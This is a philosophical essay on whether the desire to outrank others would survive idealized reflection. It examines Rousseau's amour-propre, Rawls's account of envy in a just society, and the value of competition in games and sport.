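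Even after this careful preparation, Emile wants to be first as soon as he compares himself with others. Rousseau did not expect any education to prevent that. He thought that whether Emile becomes kind or cruel would depend on where Emile believes he stands among other people and what obstacles he expects in reaching the place he wants. So the tutor has him read history, where he learns that the emperor Augustus, while ruling the greatest empire in the world, beat his head against the wall over his lost legions. Emile concludes that he wouldn't change places with the great, but he may now decide that he is wise and other men are fools. The tutor doesn't argue with him but lets flatterers and card-sharpers cheat him until he feels that he is no wiser than anyone else. Rousseau held that vanity is the one folly that only experience can cure, if even experience can.

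If that is right, idealized reflection that only gave people true information and good arguments could leave vanity untouched. Brandt's therapy might do better, because it makes people picture the facts vividly and repeatedly. But Nadia, the architect who wants to earn more than her partners, would only imagine being humbled, while Emile actually goes through it. Emile also has a tutor who stops the desire from growing. Even if his education would work, it wouldn't show that an adult who has spent decades competing could reach the same result by reflection.

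*The Social Contract* offers a remedy for adults. Citizens together make laws that apply equally to all of them. Someone who obeys such a law is not submitting to a superior, because she helped make it and it binds everyone else too. She has the same standing as any other citizen and doesn't have to flatter anyone to keep it. Rousseau also wanted to limit differences in wealth, so that no citizen would be rich enough to buy another or so poor that he had to sell himself. These measures are meant to reduce dependence, which made comparison so harmful in the Second Discourse.

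Thévenon (2014) argues that Rousseau's political project, unlike the moral education in *Emile*, presupposes that amour-propre dominates. In *Dancing in the streets*, Simpson (2024) finds in the Second Discourse an idea of freedom as something citizens achieve by continually shaping amour-propre through politics, which suggests that they never finish shaping it. Rousseau thought a society of free equals was possible but doubted that humanity would ever reach one.

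### The dispute over what Rousseau meant

John Charvet, Allan Bloom and Ernst Cassirer all held some form of the older reading, on which amour de soi is the good kind of self-love and amour-propre is the bad kind. *Rousseau and the Minimal Self* describes the usual version of this reading, in which amour-propre draws people into zero-sum contests to be the best, making the winners arrogant and the losers spiteful.

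The texts contain plenty of support for this. Rousseau writes in his note that amour-propre leads each person to think himself more important than everyone else, and that it inspires all the evils people do to one another. In *Emile* he also argues that it can never be satisfied. Suppose Vera puts herself first and wants Tom to put her first as well. If Tom is like her, neither can get what they want from the other, because each puts themselves first. If amour-propre has to take this form, it can't be reformed, and a society in which everyone has it will contain many frustrated people.

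Nicholas Dent challenged this reading in a 1988 book. He argued that only "inflamed" amour-propre, an expression he took from a passing remark of Rousseau's, is harmful, and that amour-propre itself is a need for recognition that people can satisfy harmlessly under the right conditions. *Rousseau on Self-Love* (2009) likewise denies that amour de soi is the good kind of self-love and amour-propre the bad kind.

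This reading also has support in the texts. Rousseau calls amour-propre a useful but dangerous tool, and says it turns into virtue when people extend it to others. The villagers who danced around the tree had amour-propre, and he thought their period was the happiest of all. Near the end of the Second Discourse he writes that we owe "what is best and worst among men" to the passion for distinguishing ourselves, though he adds that it has produced many bad things and only a few good ones.

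Defenders of the older reading can reply that the note defines amour-propre, and that a definition should count for more than scattered favorable remarks. Those who agree with Dent can answer that Rousseau was describing amour-propre as he found it in the unequal societies around him. In *Emile*, where he imagined better conditions, he said that the passions that grow from it could be humane or cruel. On balance Dent's reading seems better, because Rousseau would have had little reason to plan Emile's first comparisons so carefully if he thought they were bound to end badly. But anyone who adopts it has to accept that in the same passage Emile's first wish is to be first.

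Dent himself deals with that wish in *Rousseau on Amour-Propre* (1998). He argues that the "first and best rank" amour-propre leads us to claim is the position of a human being among human beings. Claiming it rules out subjecting other people, since they occupy it too. This resembles Cass's status of equals, a rank everyone can share. Joshua Cohen similarly holds that amour-propre is dangerous mainly when it becomes a desire to be better off than others, so the way to contain it is to promote equality, both in society and in what children learn to want. The text in which everybody claims a right to respect fits Cohen's view best, because a right that everybody has can't be a right to more than other people get.

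Timothy O'Hagan and Andrew Chitty think equality is only part of the solution. One reason to agree is that a desire for parity can also ruin a life. Suppose a man buys whatever his neighbours buy because he fears they will think less of him if he doesn't. He doesn't want to outdo anybody, but he gets his whole sense of his own worth from other people's opinions, and Rousseau thought this kind of dependence destroyed freedom.

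In *The Explanation of Amour-Propre*, Niko Kolodny (2010) raises a different difficulty for Rousseau's belief that people are so made that they become wicked under present conditions but would be good under others. Kolodny calls this the "thesis of possible goodness". He finds it surprisingly hard to describe even a possible psychology that would make it true, and tries to reconstruct one. If everyone is born wanting superiority, better institutions might stop people from acting on the desire but wouldn't remove it. If people are born wanting only recognition, we need to explain why living in an unequal society makes them want to be above others instead of making them angry that anyone is. Dependence explains part of this. A person who needs others' help is safer with power over them, and after a while she may come to enjoy the power itself, much as Mill's misers came to love money. But dependence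 can't be the whole explanation, because the villagers became vain and scornful before they depended on one another.

### Why not remove it

Although amour-propre does so much harm, Rousseau argues in *Emile* for reforming it rather than removing it, and his argument starts from love. Someone who loves a woman prefers her to others, and to win her love in return he has to seem preferable to others in her eyes. So he starts comparing himself with rivals. Once he finds out how pleasant it is to be loved, he wants everybody to love him.

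The last step of the argument is the weak one, because many people want one person to love them best and don't much mind what everyone else thinks. But the argument shows that love involves some comparison, and that this kind of comparison need not create losers. Vera can come first with Tom, and Idris can come first with someone else. Both can satisfy their superiority desires because they want to come first with different people.

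Neuhouser adds that removing amour-propre would do too much harm, because it would also destroy the basis of love, friendship and affirmation from others, and would leave little to give life "zest and urgency" (quoted in 修行会's *avoiding the extirpation of amour proper*, 2022). This seems right about a need for recognition of any kind, but it is much less convincing as a defence of wanting superiority, since friendships don't usually depend on one friend ranking above the other.

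He also claims, more boldly, that people couldn't reason without amour-propre. If this were true, reflection could not remove amour-propre, because anyone who lost it would lose the ability to reflect. But the argument relies on Rousseau's idea of reason, which more or less equates it with taking up the standpoint of a citizen. Someone who didn't care how she appeared to others might well find that standpoint hard to take up. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this definition rules out from the start anyone who reasons well but takes no interest in other people. Such a person could still work out the consequences of her choices, and most accounts of idealized reflection ask for little more than that.

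### Equal respect and unequal esteem

Whether everyone's amour-propre can be satisfied depends on what kind of recognition people need. Philosophers often distinguish *respect*, which people owe to anyone simply as a person or fellow citizen, from *esteem*, which is a high opinion of someone's particular qualities. (Anderson and colleagues used "respect" more loosely, and much of what they measured would count as esteem here.) A court shows equal respect by hearing everyone's case on the same terms. Esteem can be unequal without anyone doing wrong, as when an audience applauds one violinist for longer than another.

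Everyone can be respected equally because nobody has to do anything special to earn respect, but esteem is harder to share equally. For some people to be highly esteemed for a skill, others seemingly have to be less good at it. If every villager danced as well as the best dancer does now, they might all enjoy the dancing more, but they would probably stop thinking of any of them as remarkable, because people judge what is remarkable by what is usual. The villagers could admire one another for different things, but whether that would be enough for everyone is a further question.

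Neuhouser accepts this. He thinks equal respect is essential to the kind of society Rousseau wanted but won't satisfy amour-propre by itself. People also want others to recognize them as the best at something, and Neuhouser, like Rousseau, credits this wish with many of humanity's greatest achievements. A good society would therefore give people ways to pursue it, even though the results would often be unequal.

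The evidence mostly supports him against a strictly egalitarian version of the reform. Anderson and Hildreth's students, for example, got no detectable lift from high ratings that everyone shared. A follower of Rousseau could reply that growing up in a competitive society had shaped the students' reactions. That may be so, but the same could be said of any such result. A fairer test is to look at societies with little property, such as the Tsimane, where men and women also compete for status. At least some of the wish to excel seems likely to remain under good conditions.

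### Reformed or replaced

Suppose the reform works as Dent and Cohen hope. Nadia used to want to rank above her partners, and now she wants only that none of them look down on her. It is natural to say either that her old desire has survived in a better form or that a new one has replaced it.

Nadia's old desire required her to earn more than every other partner, while her new one requires only that nobody treat her as an inferior. Judged by what would satisfy it, the desire was replaced. Dent's claim that the first rank belongs to every human being doesn't change this, since someone who wanted to beat her colleagues would hardly be satisfied by a rank she shares with them.

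Defenders of the reform can reply that this objection concerns the wrong desire. Perhaps recognition was all Nadia ever wanted for its own sake, and she thought, with some encouragement from her father, that she had to come top to get it. In that case she wanted to rank above her partners only as a means to recognition. As with Yudkowsky's friend who asked for orange juice, her deeper desire survived, and she found a better way to satisfy it.

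To decide which description is correct, we could ask how Nadia would feel if every partner earned the same and all of them plainly valued her work. If she would be content, she wanted only recognition. If she would feel that something was missing, she wanted superiority as well, and a reform that left her with only a parity desire would have removed something she cared about. Many people probably want both. So the conclusion that "amour-propre survives reflection" is ambiguous. It could be true because people would still need recognition, even if nobody still wanted to be above anyone. Anyone who uses Rousseau to argue that the desire for superiority would survive must also claim that the need for recognition can't be met without superiority.

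Kolodny's later work gives a reason for treating the two desires differently. *The Pecking Order* (2023), a book about social hierarchy, argues that people have a complaint against being made someone else's inferior. A person can be inferior to someone who has power or authority over her, or whom people generally hold in higher regard. A servant whose master is kind and generous may have this complaint even though she has everything she needs. Kolodny supports the idea by arguing that it explains familiar objections to discrimination, corruption and undemocratic rule. He does not think that every difference in power is objectionable. A manager's authority matters less if it stops when the working day ends and employees can easily leave.

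Nobody seems to have a matching complaint about failing to become someone else's superior. If Nadia's partners treated her as a lesser person, she could demand that they stop, but she couldn't demand that they agree to be lesser people than she is. So if Kolodny is right, moral argument supports the desire for parity in a way that it doesn't support the desire for superiority. Nadia might accept the whole argument and still hope to come first, so it doesn't predict what people would want after hearing it. But it suggests how people could allow for that hope. Partners can admire one architect's buildings more than another's without making anyone an inferior, but they do make the less admired architect an inferior if they start listening to her less on other subjects.

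## Rawls's view that a just society would leave little reason for envy

Rousseau thought that citizens who made their laws together would have equal standing and less need to compete for esteem. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), the American philosopher John Rawls tried to work out which institutions could bring this about. He first asked what principles people would choose for their society if none of them felt envy. He then asked whether a society built on those principles would make its members envious enough to undermine it, and concluded that it would not. If he is right, much of people's concern with rank comes from insecurity about their own worth, and better institutions could reduce it without people having to reason themselves out of it.

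### Choosing principles without envy

Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know economics, politics and the laws of human psychology, but not their own class, talents, aims in life or temperament. Since none of them can tell which rules would favour her, they have no basis for bargaining, and the same arguments convince them all. He calls this situation the *original position* and the people in it the parties. He argues that they would first give everyone the same basic liberties. They would then allow unequal incomes and powers only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the inequality benefited the worst-off. This last condition is the *difference principle*.

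The parties want as much as they can get of the *primary goods*, which are things people need whatever else they want, such as liberty, opportunity, income and self-respect. They don't care how much others get. Rawls compares them to players who try to score as many points as possible and take no interest in winning. Suppose the parties have to choose between a society in which everyone has 10 units of primary goods and one in which the worst-off have 12 and the best-off have 30. They will choose the second, because it gives them at least 12 wherever they end up. Someone who hated being 18 units behind might choose the first. Rawls accepts that the parties would insist on equal shares of everything only if they were envious enough.

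Rawls leaves envy out of the first step partly because envious people will accept losses so long as others lose too, which tends to make everybody worse off. He also thinks the right principles shouldn't depend on how envious, risk-loving or domineering a population happens to be. But real people do have these feelings, so in the second step he brings envy back and asks how the chosen principles would affect it. If a society governed by them would make people so envious that it became unworkable, the parties must reconsider their choice.

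Brandt's and Railton's tests leave open whether a desire for rank would survive reflection, but Rawls stipulates that people in the original position have no such desire. Its absence there is therefore not evidence of whether reflective people would want to outrank others. Any evidence on that has to come from the second step.

### What counts as envy

Suppose Vera earns $40,000 and Tom earns $100,000. In Rawls's sense, she envies him if she is hostile to him over his higher income, even though it takes nothing from her, and would give up some of her own to reduce his. She might, for example, prefer that she earn $38,000 and he earn $60,000. If Tom would give up $5,000 to stop Vera catching up with him, he is *grudging*. If his income only makes her train for a better job, her envy is *emulative* and hurts nobody. If she thinks he owes his income to unjust rules or cheating, she feels *resentment*,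 a moral feeling that commits her to showing what the injustice was.

People can therefore have positional desires without being envious or grudging. Vera may wish she weren't poorer than Tom and still be unwilling to give up anything to make him poorer. Tom may enjoy being richer than her and still do nothing to hold her back.

The definition also leaves out cases in which one person's gain is another's loss. In poor peasant societies, people who believe that the total amount of wealth is fixed will think that anyone who has more leaves less for the rest. Rawls says that if they were right, justice would require equal shares, and what looks like envy among them may be resentment. He thinks wealth in general isn't fixed, because cooperation produces more of it. But the supply of houses overlooking a bay is fixed, so Vera need not be envious in his sense if she minds that Tom can outbid her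 for one.

Rawls worries more about *general envy*, which worse-off people feel towards a better-off class for its wealth and opportunities, than about *particular envy*, which people feel towards a rival who has won the office or the lover they both wanted.

Rawls considers envy a vice, except when the gap between people is so large that it wounds the self-respect of those below and nobody could reasonably expect them to feel otherwise. He calls this envy *excusable* and adds that satisfying it would make those who feel it better off. The second step therefore depends on how much excusable envy a just society would produce.

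### Why self-respect matters so much

Rawls calls self-respect perhaps the most important primary good. A person who has it is sure that her plan of life is worth carrying out, and confident that she can do so as far as it is in her power. She can't enjoy pursuing a plan whose worth she doubts, and she gives up if she doubts her own ability. Without self-respect "nothing may seem worth doing", so income and liberty would be of little use to her. Rawls infers that the parties in the original position would accept almost any other loss to avoid social conditions that undermine self-respect.

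Rawls says people are more likely to think their plans worthwhile if the plans use their abilities in interesting ways and if others they esteem appreciate what they do. Neither condition requires outranking anybody. The members of an amateur choir may sing far worse than professionals, but if the music challenges them and they enjoy one another's singing, the choir can meet both conditions. Rawls says the absolute level of achievement is irrelevant, and that it is normally enough for each person to belong to one such group. Failing at other things need not hurt, because what people are ashamed of depends on what they are trying to do, so someone who never wanted to be a musician isn't ashamed of having no ear for music.

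Some people, however, have plans that are themselves positional. Nadia, the architect, wants to be the best-paid partner in her firm. Her colleagues' admiration for her buildings may not help her achieve that, and no society could promise success to every partner with the same plan. Rawls assumes that people can adjust their aims to their situation, so he would presumably expect Nadia to want something else if she lived where pay brought no special regard. That prediction about her superiority desire may be true, but it needs support.

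### Three conditions for hostile envy

According to Rawls, people are liable to hostile envy when they doubt their own worth and feel unable to do anything worthwhile. He thinks this would be less common in a *well-ordered society*, where everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that their institutions follow them. Citizens have the same rights and treat one another as equals in public life. The better-off have more only on terms that also benefit the rest, and nobody considers them morally more deserving. The worse-off therefore have no reason to consider themselves inferior.

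Envy also becomes more likely when daily life keeps reminding people of the gap in ways that humiliate them. Rawls admits that the difference principle could in theory allow enormous inequalities in return for tiny gains to the worst-off, but he expects the gaps to be moderate in practice. Pearson (2023) suggests in *Warding off the Evil Eye* that this is because very rich citizens would have an unfair advantage in politics, which the principle of equal liberty forbids. Rawls also expects people to belong to many different associations and to compare themselves mainly with others in their own, so that society divides into "noncomparing groups". Members of different groups meet as equal citizens, and the rich don't show off.

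The third condition is that people see no way to relieve their feelings except by making the better-off lose something. Rawls says only that a well-ordered society, as much as any other, offers constructive alternatives. In *Envy as a Civic Emotion*, Protasi finds a more helpful suggestion from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who connects this point with the variety of associations. In a society with many kinds of achievement, someone who does badly at one thing has a chance to succeed at another.

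Rawls's view therefore depends heavily on the noncomparing groups, which Pearson calls highly unrealistic. Friends and relatives often have very different incomes and prospects. Protasi mentions a teenager who envies her richer friends because they get educational opportunities she doesn't, and someone who envies a brother for his better pension. They can't avoid these comparisons by staying within their own circle. Affection doesn't prevent envy either, which casts some doubt on the "civic friendship" that Rawls expects to bind citizens together.

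Protasi also cites evidence that envy arises mostly from small inequalities. This supports Rawls on envy between classes, since it suggests that people seldom envy those far above them. But it also suggests that envy could be more common in an egalitarian society, where more people are close enough to compare themselves. Pearson argues that such a society would have more particular envy than most, because it would also encourage people to compete for political office and in markets. Rawls saw no reason why particular envy should be worse in his society than in any other.

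Pearson's main example is ancient Greece. The historian Jacob Burckhardt thought that greater equality among free Greeks had let people of different classes compete with one another in everything from drama to eating. Plutarch reports that when the Athenian general Nicias negotiated peace with Sparta in 421 BC, his rival Alcibiades was so envious of the credit Nicias received that he set out to wreck the treaty. But Plutarch was writing some five hundred years later, and one politician's motives don't show how common envy was. Athens also kept slaves, so it was far from just by Rawls's standards. Still, its male citizens had something like the equal public standing that Rawls hoped would reduce envy, and it doesn't seem to have had that effect.

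Rawls mostly explains why it is painful to be below others, and says little about why it is pleasant to be above them. He says that if the conditions for envy disappear, those for grudgingness probably will too. This would follow if people held others down only because they felt insecure, but someone can be perfectly confident and still enjoy being above other people. Rawls also says that a full check should cover tendencies to dominate and to submit, and regrets that he has to leave them out.

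### Losers without an excuse

A different objection is that a just society would be harder on the people at the bottom, because they could no longer blame injustice. Michael Young's satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) imagined a Britain that sorts people by intelligence and effort, where the lower classes have to accept that they are where they belong. Rawls discussed this danger and agreed that equality of opportunity can mean merely "an equal chance to leave the less fortunate behind". But under the difference principle, talented people may profit from their talents only in ways that help those who have less. He added that society would spend money on educating less able people to enrich their lives, even where this did little for production.

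*Zizek on Hayek* (Sanchez, 2009) quotes a passage in which the philosopher Slavoj Žižek says that Rawls's society would be terrifying for the same reason as Young's. A person with low status would know that it was fully justified and could not blame her failure on social injustice. Žižek predicts an explosion of resentment. Rawls would call it envy, since these people would have no injustice to point to.

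Rocksalted's *Summary of Dupuy on Social Hierarchy* lists four excuses that, according to the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, can keep low rank from being humiliating. People may think that something outside them imposed the ranking regardless of their worth, that it came out of social struggles and not merit, that it reflects luck in genes and family, or that it results from forces too complex to control. A just society would take away some of these excuses, but Rawls insists on the one about luck. He holds that nobody deserves their natural talents or starting place in society, and that even the character that makes someone work hard depends largely on a fortunate upbringing, so Žižek is wrong that people at the bottom would have no excuse.

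Being able to blame bad luck may not be enough to preserve a person's self-respect. Rawls holds that self-respect consists partly of confidence in one's abilities. A man whose hands shake can truly say that it isn't his fault he never became a surgeon. This excuse protects him from reproach, but it doesn't give him that confidence unless he finds something else that he wants to do and can do.

People may also be unable to see their position as a matter of luck. Dupuy and Aaron Ben-Ze'ev argue that people judge it by what they think they deserve. Rawls wants them to judge it by their legitimate expectations, meaning what the rules of a fair system entitle them to for what they have done. Kuhn de Oliveira (2024), in *The problem of envy in ideal and nonideal theory*, answers that this criticism can't undermine Rawls's account of a fully just society, though the tendency it describes is an obstacle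 to achieving one. She adds that the successful do more harm than the unsuccessful by thinking in terms of desert, because they have more power to change the rules in their own favour.

She is probably right about the successful. But her defence of Rawls works only if people who grew up in a just society would not see high pay as a sign of merit. The second step of his argument is supposed to test the principles against what people are actually like. If people learn to see success as a sign of merit, a just society could teach them to see it differently. But if that habit is as hard to change as the concern for rank, the test has to include it, which makes the test much harder to pass.

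### Whether the parties should know about envy

Tomlin (2008), in *Envy, facts and justice*, argues that Rawls considers envy too late. Rawls wants principles of justice to rest on the facts of human psychology, and he treats envy as one of those facts. Tomlin concludes that, to be consistent, Rawls should let the parties in the original position know about envy when they choose the principles.

A party who feels no envy could still take into account that she will feel it later. In the earlier example, she chooses between a society in which everyone has 10 units and one in which the worst-off have 12 and the best-off 30. If she learns that being so far behind would hurt her self-respect as much as losing 3 units, the worst place in the unequal society is worth 9 units to her. She should then choose equality, although she envies nobody.

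Rawls can reach the same result by another route. He concedes that some people's sense of their own worth may depend on their income and position. In that case, he says, legislators can count the damage to self-respect when they work out how well the worst-off are doing, which would make some inequalities unacceptable. He calls this an unwelcome complication, but it means he and Tomlin may not differ much over excusable envy. They differ more over ordinary envy, which Rawls thinks people should try to overcome and would not let shape the principles of justice.

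Rawls had a particular reason to keep envy out of the original position. As Kuhn de Oliveira recounts, conservative and libertarian writers such as Friedrich Hayek and Helmut Schoeck were arguing that demands for equality came from envy. Rawls could reply that principles people would choose without envy couldn't come from it. Letting the parties take envy into account would weaken that reply. In *Is There a Role for Envy in a Liberal Theory?*, Frye (2014) agrees with Rawls, arguing that bringing the better-off down when nobody else gains damages the reciprocity a just society depends on. Frye adds that envy may still be useful in an unjust society, where it can move people to act when better motives are lacking.

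### Equal citizenship as a rank for everyone

Rawls expects people in a just society to still care about status, but to get it from something other than wealth. If status depended on wealth, one person could gain it only if someone else lost it, so cooperation could not give people more of it overall. He therefore proposes to base status on the rights and liberties of citizens, which everyone can hold equally.

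Feudal and caste societies limit envy in another way. Their members compare themselves only with others of their own rank, and each may believe that providence has given him his place. Rawls rejects this solution because it depends on a false belief, and the members of a well-ordered society must know the general facts about how their institutions work. This requirement makes his proposal more relevant to idealized reflection than the envy-free original position is. A peasant might well stop being content with his rank if he learned that nothing in nature fixed it, but the contentment of a citizen who has equal rights doesn't depend on a similar false belief.

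Cass gives a further argument for equal civic status. Unequal incomes can leave the poorest with more than they would have under equality, because total income can grow. But if some citizens rank high in civic status, others must rank low, and those others are worse placed than they would be as equals. So people who care most about the worst-off should favour equal civic status. So should people who think that everyone must have enough, since Cass argues that having enough civic status means having as much as anyone else. Cass allows that someone who gave the worst-off only a little extra weight might accept an inferior class in return for large benefits to everybody else, but few people would find that plausible.

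Other philosophers object that unequal relationships can be harmless, such as those between a follower and a respectful guru or an employee and a boss with limited powers. Cass replies that we find these cases harmless because we assume the people in them are equal citizens.

Equal legal rights may not be enough to give people equal civic status, however. Cass thinks that whether unequal education or wealth undermines that status depends on what the advantage lets people do and what others take it to mean. If better-educated people had no extra power and nobody thought more highly of them, their education would not make them a superior class. Cass also imagines a society so rich that people need cashmere shirts and crocodile-leather shoes to be respected. Someone without them could live in comfort, have every legal right and still be an outsider. Success within a group may not be enough either.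 A disabled athlete who wins at the Paralympics may respect herself more but still face stigma everywhere else.

Even if all this went well, the argument would show that equality is the best arrangement of civic status for those who would otherwise be at the bottom, but not that people with equal civic status will want no other kind of status. Equal civic status meets their parity desires as citizens but leaves any superiority desires unmet.

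### What would count as evidence

Rawls predicts that people who are sure of their equal standing will care less about their place in other rankings. An experiment could test this on a small scale. Researchers could divide people into groups that make decisions together. In some groups, every member would be guaranteed an equal say, while in the rest, each member's say would depend on how the others rated them. Members could then spend real money either to reduce what others earned or to move up a public ranking that had no further consequences. If Rawls is right, people with a guaranteed equal say should spend less on both. If they spent less on reducing others' earnings but just as much on the ranking, equal standing would have reduced envy but not the desire for superiority.

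An hour in a laboratory is very different from living as a citizen, so it would help to study people who gained equal rights, for example when women won the vote or when legal segregation ended. Researchers could test whether these people afterwards cared less about relative income than similar people whose position had not changed. The results would be hard to interpret, because such reforms often change incomes as well, and people who have just become equals may start comparing themselves with a group they used to think out of reach. Their concern with rank could then increase for a while even if Rawls is right about the long run.

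The available evidence gives Rawls only limited support. Bottan and colleagues' results suggest that Americans still care a good deal about whether others think they are rich, even though they have equal votes. A follower of Rawls can answer that neither the United States nor any other country is close to well-ordered by his standards. But if that answer is always available, no observation could count against his view. A fairer test would compare existing countries. If Rawls is right, people in countries with more secure rights and more equal incomes should give up less of their own income to be ahead of others, and they should more often be content with a society in which everyone earns $50,000.

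## The view that competition in games and sport is worth keeping

Unlike singing well in a choir, winning at tennis requires someone else to lose. If reflection removed every wish to do better than others, it would apparently also remove tennis, chess, football and most Olympic events. Several philosophers think a well-informed person would keep these contests. If they are right, one kind of desire to outdo others might survive reflection without making people enemies.

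### What a game is

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Reiland's *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude* divides Suits's full definition into three conditions, and golf meets all of them.

1. The player tries to bring about something that she could describe without mentioning the game. In golf, this is that a ball ends up in a hole in the ground.
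2. She uses only means that the rules permit, and the rules forbid more efficient ones. The golfer could carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in the hole, but she has to hit it with a club and play it from wherever it lands.
3. She accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible. If she carried the ball she would save time, but she wouldn't be playing golf.

Because of the third condition, hardship doesn't count as a game. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he would be glad to have the machine.

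Suits's definition of a game does not require an opponent. A mountaineer who climbs a peak she could have reached by helicopter is playing a game in his sense, and nobody loses when she reaches the top. A defence of games therefore does not by itself show that competition is worth keeping.

### Why anyone would want obstacles

Hurka and Tasioulas disagree in *Games and the Good* about what makes games worth playing. Hurka thinks it is their difficulty. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement, unless a disability makes it hard, and building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale. These cases seem to differ mainly in difficulty. Hurka also appeals to Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people the experience of doing whatever they like. Someone plugged into it might believe she was climbing Everest, but she wouldn't be, and her life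 seems worse for that. Hurka infers that actually achieving a goal is good in itself, as knowledge is.

Hurka offers a deliberately artificial way to measure this good. Suppose a golfer achieves seven unrelated goals, each worth one unit, for a total of seven. If four of the goals are instead means to two others, two for each, and those two are means to the seventh, then each goal gets one unit plus another for every goal below it. The four at the bottom are worth one each, the two in the middle three each, and the one at the top seven, so the total is 4 + 6 + 7 = 17. Complex plans are harder to carry out because they can fail in more places, and on this measure they are also worth more. The final goal can be as trivial as getting a ball into a hole, so for Hurka the value of golf lies entirely in how the golfer gets it there.

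John Tasioulas replies that the main good in games is play, not achievement. Either view could explain why a person who knew all the facts would keep playing golf, but neither shows that she would want anyone to lose.

Opponents matter in games because they are unusually good obstacles. A crossword gets easier as the solver improves, but a rival who is also improving stays hard to beat. Robert Simon built an account of sport on this idea, and he and two colleagues defined competition in sport as a "mutually acceptable quest for excellence through challenge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) explains that they think losers can benefit as well as winners, because competitors push one another to play better. In their view, victory matters mainly as a sign that someone has played well.

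The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Competition as Cooperation*, objects that people don't play this way. If basketball players only wanted to develop and display their skill, a player should pass up an easy shot for a harder one and try to help the other team improve. Teammates do something like this when they train together, but in a match they try to win.

### Wanting to win for a while

Nguyen's own account allows for that. *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019) distinguishes two ways of playing. An *achievement player* wants to win, either for its own sake or for something that follows from winning, such as money or honour. A *striving player* temporarily takes on the wish to win because she wants the struggle, which reverses the usual order of choosing a means for the sake of an end.

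Nguyen and his wife, for example, play racquetball for exercise and fun, and are evenly matched. Suppose a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept, since he would win more often. Nguyen thinks he could reasonably refuse, because the games would become lopsided and neither would enjoy them. He tries as hard as he can to win during a game, but does nothing between games to win more often. Party games such as Twister are another example. The best moment comes when everybody falls over, but it's only funny if they were trying to stay up.

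A striving player's desire to win can be real even though she will give it up when the game ends. It has to be real for the struggle to be any good. Most people have played against an opponent who wasn't trying and know how dull that is.

Suppose Vera and Tom are both striving players. During a match, each has a superiority desire, and at most one of them can satisfy it. But both want the match to happen, and each wants the other to try hard. When Tom returns Vera's best shots, he frustrates her desire to win the point but gives her the hard-fought match she wanted. Anyone who hoped to give them both what they would want on reflection could let them play without deciding who should win.

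Nguyen says this works only if the game suits the players. It can fail even when everyone has agreed to play and follows the rules. Nguyen imagines an expert martial artist who seeks out cocky beginners, gets their consent and humiliates them. They learn that they were overconfident, but they don't get a struggle worth having. Some people love Diplomacy, a board game in which players lie to one another, while others are miserable playing it. With the right game, even an unpleasant player can be good company. Nguyen has more than once rescued a dinner from a belligerent guest by bringing out a board game. The guest tried to crush everybody, and the others enjoyed resisting.

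*Competition as Cooperation* says that striving players value the struggle itself, but Nguyen's later definition also covers people who run marathons for their health. In *Defending Games*, a reply to Hurka and others, Nguyen argues that the value of struggling against obstacles may lie in achievement, beauty, education or fitness. This strengthens the case for competition, because a reader can reject Hurka's view of difficulty and still see why people want opponents.

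### Players who want to be the best

Scott Kretchmar, another philosopher of sport, thinks that accounts like Simon's underestimate how much athletes care about winning. Athletes want to *have won*, and they still care about it after the match. To Kretchmar, talk of cooperation sounds like something losers say afterwards. Nguyen grants that many people play as Kretchmar describes, and says that for them a game is zero-sum.

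Most players probably want both the struggle and the win. Suppose a match is worth 5 units to each player whatever the result, and that winning adds *w* units while losing subtracts *w*. The winner then gains 5 + *w* and the loser gains 5 − *w*. If *w* is 0, both are pure striving players and both gain 5. If *w* is 3, the loser still gains 2. If *w* is 8, the loser ends up 3 units worse off than if she had not played.

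Even then, both may have good reason to play. If Vera and Tom are equally likely to win, each can expect 5 units on average, however large *w* is. But if Tom wins nine times out of ten and *w* is 8, Vera can expect 5 + 0.8 − 7.2, or −1.4 units, and should find someone else to play. So people who care a great deal about winning, and are less detached than Nguyen's ideal player, can still endorse their contests in advance if they get something from the struggle and have a fair chance.

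Hemmingsen (2020) rejects both Simon's account and Nguyen's, and argues that sport is always valuable in at least one way, because it turns an *inimicus* (Latin for a personal enemy) into a *hostis* (an enemy in war, whom one can fight without hating). If this is right, players who badly want to win can benefit too.

A harder case is someone who wants to be the best in the world. Her wish doesn't end with a match, and at most one of the people who share it can succeed at a time. Dunkle (2019) offers her some support in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*. Like Hurka, Dunkle thinks that harder achievements are worth more, but he measures difficulty by how much effort a task would take an average competitor. This explains why a virtuoso who plays a demanding violin piece with ease has still achieved something. It also means that the value of her achievement depends on how good other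 violinists are, so playing the piece would be worth less if most of them came to find it easy. If Dunkle is right, a person who wants to outdo others may want something that makes her life better, and learning more facts wouldn't change her mind.

But Dunkle's account doesn't imply that someone has to come first to achieve something. A philosopher who writes a groundbreaking book has achieved something if the average philosopher would have found it hard to write, and several philosophers can do that in the same year. Dunkle also compares people with past competitors, so in principle everyone now alive could do better than average. The account is less convincing about private struggles. A woman who learns to walk again after a stroke has surely achieved a lot, although the average person walks without effort. Dunkle could compare her only with other stroke patients, but then the value of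 what she did depends on whom we choose to compare her with.

### When a living depends on winning

Professional athletes are paid partly according to rank, so losing can reduce their income as well as disappoint them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a resulting difference in outlook. Professionals tend to accept whatever raises their chance of winning, while amateurs often object to strategic fouls and even to professional coaches because these make the game worse as a game. Hurka imagines a golfer who plays only for money. He follows the rules because he has to play golf to get paid, so he is playing a game in Suits's sense, but he would stop at once if someone paid him the same to stay at home. If a rival beats him, he misses out on the money, which is all he wanted from playing.

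Few real professionals are like that, and Nguyen accepts that a poker player can want both the money and the struggle. In the arithmetic above, prize money mostly increases *w*. A player can treat a bad season as part of a career she chose if she could live decently by coaching, but not if she would lose her home.

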